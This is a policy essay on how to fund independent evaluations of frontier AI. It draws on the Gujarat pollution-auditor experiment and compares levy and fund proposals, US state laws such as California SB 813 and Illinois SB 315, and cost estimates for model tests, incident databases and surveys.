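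When the tested company pays, the budget grows with the amount of testing, but payment tends to bias findings towards the payer. Defenders of company fees say that rules can require evaluators to be licensed, ban fees that depend on the result, and limit how much an evaluator earns from one client. Brundage and colleagues note that in other fields this limit is typically 10% or 15% of a firm's annual fees. An evaluator whose clients all pay the same would need at least seven to keep each below 15%, and at least eleven to keep each below 10%. There are hardly that many frontier AI developers, so the evaluator would need other customers.

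Insurers lose money if they underestimate a risk, so they have reason to want accurate tests. Steam boilers are a good precedent. After one exploded at a German brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure them. The association grew into the TÜV inspection system. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, cite this example but doubt that insurance alone will work for AI, whose risks are less local than a boiler's. An insurer that has promised to pay up to $1 billion loses the same amount in a $1 billion accident as in a $50 billion one, so it has little reason to find out which is more likely. Clear liability laws would help with ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, but they can't make an insurer pay more than it has.

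A levy makes companies pay for evaluations without letting them choose who does them, but it gives one administrator power over the whole field. If companies gained influence over that administrator, they would compromise every evaluation. Supporters can reply that published rules and outside audits would restrain the administrator, and that separating payment from choice worked in an experiment on factory pollution.

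### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit an outside emissions audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, though the system had strong safeguards on paper. Audit teams had to requalify every two years, no firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off an auditor for a false report.

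Regulators, auditors and factory owners all told researchers that the audits were unreliable. Factories that reported a payment had paid 24,000 rupees on average, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test an alternative on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, 240 factories kept the old system. The other 233, chosen at random, had new rules:

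1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings. Half of these back-checks took place within ten days of the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The auditors whose readings were furthest from the back-checks got 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000, and the more accurate half got 52,500.

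Near the end, the researchers also back-checked some factories under the old system, without telling their auditors in advance.

| Outcome | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | 5% |
| Readings for airborne particles reported just under the limit (75–100% of it) | 73% | 39% |
| Average understatement of pollution, in standard deviations | 0.30 | 0.09 |

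A standard deviation here measures how much pollution readings normally vary. The new rules removed about four-fifths of the false reports of compliance, but some cheating continued. Under the new rules, auditors reported 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while back-checks found only 14% in that range.

The most informative result comes from the audit firms that worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and fifteen in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant under the new rules than under the old ones, so the improvement didn't come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

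Factories also polluted less under the new rules, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The estimate is sensitive to a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the highest 1% of readings cuts it to 0.11.

The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because the dirtiest factories made nearly all the reductions. These factories had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a factory's utilities in over 70% of cases when a reading was more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% when it was up to one and a half times the limit.

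Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Two years may also be too short for factories and auditors to find new ways to collude.

### What would carry over to AI

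The flat fee from a central pool would be the easiest part to copy, if it is high enough to pay for a thorough evaluation. In Gujarat, the new fee was nearly twice the going rate, and more auditors volunteered than the researchers could use. A generous AI fund might also attract new evaluators.

Someone other than the company could also assign the evaluator, but random assignment needs a large pool. Gujarat had between 34 and 42 audit firms at work. Suppose that only three AI evaluators can test for biological risks, and that each has a 50% chance of a serious conflict of interest with any given company. The chance that all three are unsuitable is

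0.5³ = 12.5%

so one company in eight would have no acceptable evaluator. With eight evaluators the chance falls to 0.4%. Until the pool grows, an administrator would have to match evaluators to companies by hand, or combine specialists from several organisations under one that takes responsibility for the result.

Back-checks would work if the company kept the same version of the model available, but the rate would have to be higher than in Gujarat. There, around 165 factories under the new rules filed audits each year, with three visits each, so a 20% rate meant roughly 100 back-checks. Six AI developers with two audits each a year would produce 12 audits, and 20% of those is two or three. A fund would need to re-check perhaps half of the 12 to learn much about any particular evaluator.

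The accuracy bonus used in Gujarat probably shouldn't be used for AI risk assessments. A chimney has a true emission level, so two competent engineers should get about the same reading. But two teams can agree that an AI model is safe because both overlooked the same problem, and a bonus for agreement would penalise a team that found it.

Honest reports change what companies do only if bad results also have consequences. Factories cut their pollution because the regulator could shut them down, and in most places no regulator has comparable power over an AI developer.

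### A compulsory levy and its models

Kalkar and colleagues propose a fund for AI evaluation that would work roughly like the central pool in Gujarat, using the companies' own money. By law, the companies would pay in advance, with fees based on expected workload and a sliding scale for smaller firms. One body would decide which evaluators qualify. A separately governed administrator would collect the fees, choose an evaluator for each job and pay for the work.

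Evaluators would bid by submitting a plan of what they would test and what access they needed. The administrator would check the quality of the plans first and compare prices only among those that were good enough. A company could object to an evaluator over a documented conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but couldn't pick a replacement. Evaluators would be paid for finishing agreed stages of the work, and would earn nothing extra for a favourable result or for finding more faults.

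The money would go into five accounts: evaluations, a reserve for repeat tests and incidents, grants for new methods and new evaluators, public reporting, and administration. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could block spending from the reserve. Such a reserve would have been useful at Anthropic, where no second team had checked the evidence behind METR's November estimate.

Kalkar and colleagues draw on several existing institutions, but each matches only part of the proposal.

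| Model | What it offers | Where the comparison stops |
|---|---|---|
| Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees US auditors | Companies must pay a yearly fee by law and face legal action if they don't | The fee pays for overseeing auditors; companies still hire and pay their own |
| US drug user fees, since 1992 | Drug companies pay for the review of their own products | A public agency does the reviewing, so nobody has to choose among evaluators |
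| Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution | The US government and carmakers share the cost; separate committees run and review the research | It does research and does not certify one company's product |
| Meta's Oversight Board, which hears appeals about content on Meta's platforms | Meta put $130 million into a trust that it cannot revoke | The board still needs Meta to top up the trust |

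The PCAOB comparison can easily mislead because Congress left clients paying their auditors when it created the board after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies. Duflo and colleagues note that three former heads of the US financial regulator supported requiring companies to change auditors regularly, and that Congress did not adopt the idea. Copying the PCAOB exactly would therefore give AI a well-funded inspector of evaluators, but Anthropic would still pay Accenture.

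The Gujarat experiment tested the other half of the idea. Its auditors received their pay from a common pool, but the researchers raised that money themselves rather than requiring the 233 factories to contribute. The experiment is therefore good evidence about assigning and paying auditors, but it provides no evidence about collecting a levy.

Kalkar and colleagues' plan involves a licensing body, a fund administrator, certifiers, research institutions to validate the tests, and an authority to settle disputes over access. They acknowledge that many of these don't yet exist. That is a lot of organisations for half a dozen frontier developers, but it makes more sense given their wider aim, which is to cover not only businesses that build AI but also those that use it, such as a school system that buys an AI tutor. Kalkar and colleagues also have an interest in the outcome, since two of them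 organise a forum that provides shared testing methods, the kind of work that the third account would support.

### A voluntary fund and an auditing scheme

Koivula and Tlaie want companies to start a fund without waiting for a law. Each would contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, and an independent nonprofit would select and pay the assessors. At the spending levels they cite,

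0.0005 × $19 billion = $9.5 million
0.0005 × $100 billion = $50 million

per company per year. They compare this with what large American companies typically pay for a financial audit. The contribution would rise automatically as companies built more data centres. The fund would also rotate assessors and give them a protected way to report interference.

A common fund of voluntary contributions could begin sooner than a levy, but a company that disliked the assessors could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, provide the first money. The Forum's own report on outside assessments rightly notes that few organisations can do the work well. It also describes developers as engaging assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", which leaves the timing and depth to the developers. If that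 continues, a common fund would remove only one of their means of control.

Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, which differ in how much confidence an audit should provide. Their view on payment depends on the level.

| Level | What the auditor does | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tests models over weeks or a few months, mostly taking the company's word for the rest | $300,000–$600,000 |
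| 2 | Gathers direct evidence over several months and checks that the tested model is the one in use | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Has full access for years and can detect most concealment | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Can detect determined deception, including small hidden training runs | Several million dollars a year |

They call these costs very uncertain and consider level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible today. They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 soon for the leading ones. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay. At levels 1 and 2, the company may pay, subject to rules on disclosure and dependence.

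Kalkar's proposal is a sensible way to phase out company fees, but it allows them at the levels that auditors can achieve now. Brundage and colleagues seem aware of the problem. In January 2026 they called for progress on alternatives by the end of the year, and listed insurers, regulators, business customers and levies as possible payers without recommending one. Kalkar's proposal is a serious answer to that call, but the main American laws passed since then have kept the AI company as the auditor's customer.

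### What the law settles

California's SB 813, which the governor signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by the start of 2028. According to GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page, these organizations may accept payment from the companies they assess "at reasonable market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the results. Developers don't have to hire one. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, a court may consider that the system passed an audit, but this doesn't decide the case.

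One earlier draft of the bill would have created a state commission that could charge evaluators fees to cover its costs, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). An even earlier draft would have given certified developers a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions. The presumption would have made a lenient certificate very valuable, so dropping it probably improved the law. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a state register of AI auditors with standards for independence, as CIO Dive reported.

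Illinois is the first state to require audits. SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The law covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year, and the audits start in January 2028 (Latham & Watkins, 2026). Kalkar and colleagues quote the law as requiring auditors to be "financially independent" of the companies. But the developer still picks its auditor, as in the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

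The penalties are modest too. A first violation costs up to $1 million, about the price of one level 2 audit, and later ones cost up to $3 million. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $3 million is 0.6% of that revenue, and it is a much smaller share for the largest developers.

Illinois has the beginnings of a levy. Large developers must register and pay fees, which Rewind 93.5, a local radio station, described as proportional and meant to cover the cost of administering the act. The state could later raise those fees, choose the auditors itself and pay them with that money. That would need another law, but an amendment might have some chance of passing, since the House passed SB 315 by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

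Kalkar and colleagues list two federal proposals that would require developers to undergo an assessment every six months: the FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June. Neither is law. The draft would protect evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state laws.

| Law or proposal | Must developers use an evaluator? | Who selects the evaluator | Who pays |
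|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | No | The company | The company may pay |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yes, yearly from 2028 | The company | The company, in practice |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Yes, twice a year | Commerce Department licenses the candidates; final choice apparently open | Apparently open |
| Great American AI Act (draft) | Yes, twice a year | A centre within the Commerce Department licenses the candidates; final choice apparently open | Apparently open |

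A licence keeps out incompetent evaluators, but it doesn't stop a company from choosing the most lenient of the competent ones. Gujarat's auditors, for example, had licences. Connecticut's pilot scheme will approve up to five evaluators, which could make it a little harder to find a lenient one, but companies take part voluntarily.

### Incident databases, computing power and surveys

Nearly all of these laws and proposals concern tests and audits of AI companies and their systems. The other three kinds of measurement need different funding arrangements, partly because there is no single company that it would make sense to bill.

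**Incident databases** need a small, steady income to pay editors. Kalkar's fund would not provide it, because its grants for shared work are time-limited and its public reporting account covers only evaluation findings. A sixth account for permanent public data would provide that income.

A trust like Meta's might be better still, if the donor put in enough at the start. At a 4% return after inflation, a database that costs $1 million a year would need

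$1 million / 0.04 = $25 million

to run indefinitely. That is slightly more than Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI in October 2026. Neither a donor nor a compliance company could then threaten to cut off the database, although the trustees would have to make sure that its editors still did good work.

**Estimates of computing power** would gain most from compulsory disclosure to a public body, which could publish rounded figures if exact ones are too sensitive. A private tracker would still be useful for checking the official figures, just as online prices showed that Argentina's official inflation rate was false. A levy on companies could safely fund the tracker if no company could reduce its contribution after an unwelcome estimate.

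**Expert surveys** suit the Health Effects Institute's model. Several donors, or donors and a government, could share the cost while a separate committee chose the questions and the sample. A sponsor concerned mainly with extinction would then also help pay for questions about other risks, such as deepfakes. The sponsors would have to commit to repeating the survey. A levy on AI companies is a poor fit because they have less reason to pay for a survey than for a safety test, and their employees are among the people surveyed.

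### What it would cost

Published budgets give a rough idea of the annual cost of all four kinds. The low estimate is for a basic service, while the high estimate includes larger teams and the existing specialist testers.

| Kind of measurement | Low estimate, per year | High estimate, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Incident databases | $0.7 million: the AI Incident Database's known grants from 2022, counted as one year's budget | $3.0 million: 15 staff at $150,000 each, plus $750,000 for software and translation |
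| Computing power | $2.5 million: half of Epoch AI's 2025 spending | $8.5 million: all of that spending, plus 70% growth |
| Expert surveys | $0.5 million: one large survey, a follow-up of nonrespondents and two staff | $2.6 million: the same, plus a third of the Forecasting Research Institute's three-year grant |
| Model tests | $19.8 million: audits of six developers | $139.8 million: the same audits, plus METR and the British and American government testers |
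| **Total** | **$23.5 million** | **$153.9 million** |

The low figure for model tests assumes two level 2 audits a year for each of six developers, at $1 million each. It adds re-checks of half of them at half the price, and the cost of using the models. For the last item, the only good guide is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, which used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. So

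(12 × $1 million) + (6 × $0.5 million) + (12 × $0.4 million) = $19.8 million

The high figure adds $24 million for METR, $86 million for the UK institute (£66 million at $1.30 to the pound) and $10 million for the American centre (based on its forerunner's 2024 budget). It counts some work twice, because METR would probably carry out some of the audits. But level 2 audits could easily cost more than $1 million. Neither estimate includes Kalkar's tests of AI in schools, hospitals and offices, which could cost much more than everything in the table.

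Even the high total is small for this industry. If six developers spent an average of $50 billion a year on AI infrastructure, about the middle of Koivula and Tlaie's range, a 0.05% levy on that spending would raise $150 million, almost enough to cover the high total. A 0.008% levy would cover the low total. Anthropic's share of its plan with Accenture, at least $200 million a year, would more than cover the high total.

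Incident databases, compute tracking and surveys together cost between $3.7 million and $14.1 million, or 9% to 16% of the total. A legislature that had already created a levy for model tests could therefore add all three at little extra cost. If the levy excluded them, these three kinds of data, which outsiders can produce without a company's permission, would still depend on a few donors.

The shortage of evaluators would be a bigger obstacle than the cost. If each audit took five people four months, and each re-check took half as much work, the basic programme would need

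(12 × 20 + 6 × 10) / 12 = 25 person-years

every year, the equivalent of METR's entire listed technical staff. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide specialise in evaluating frontier AI, and many of them already have other jobs to do. Illinois's first compulsory audits are due to begin in 13 months.
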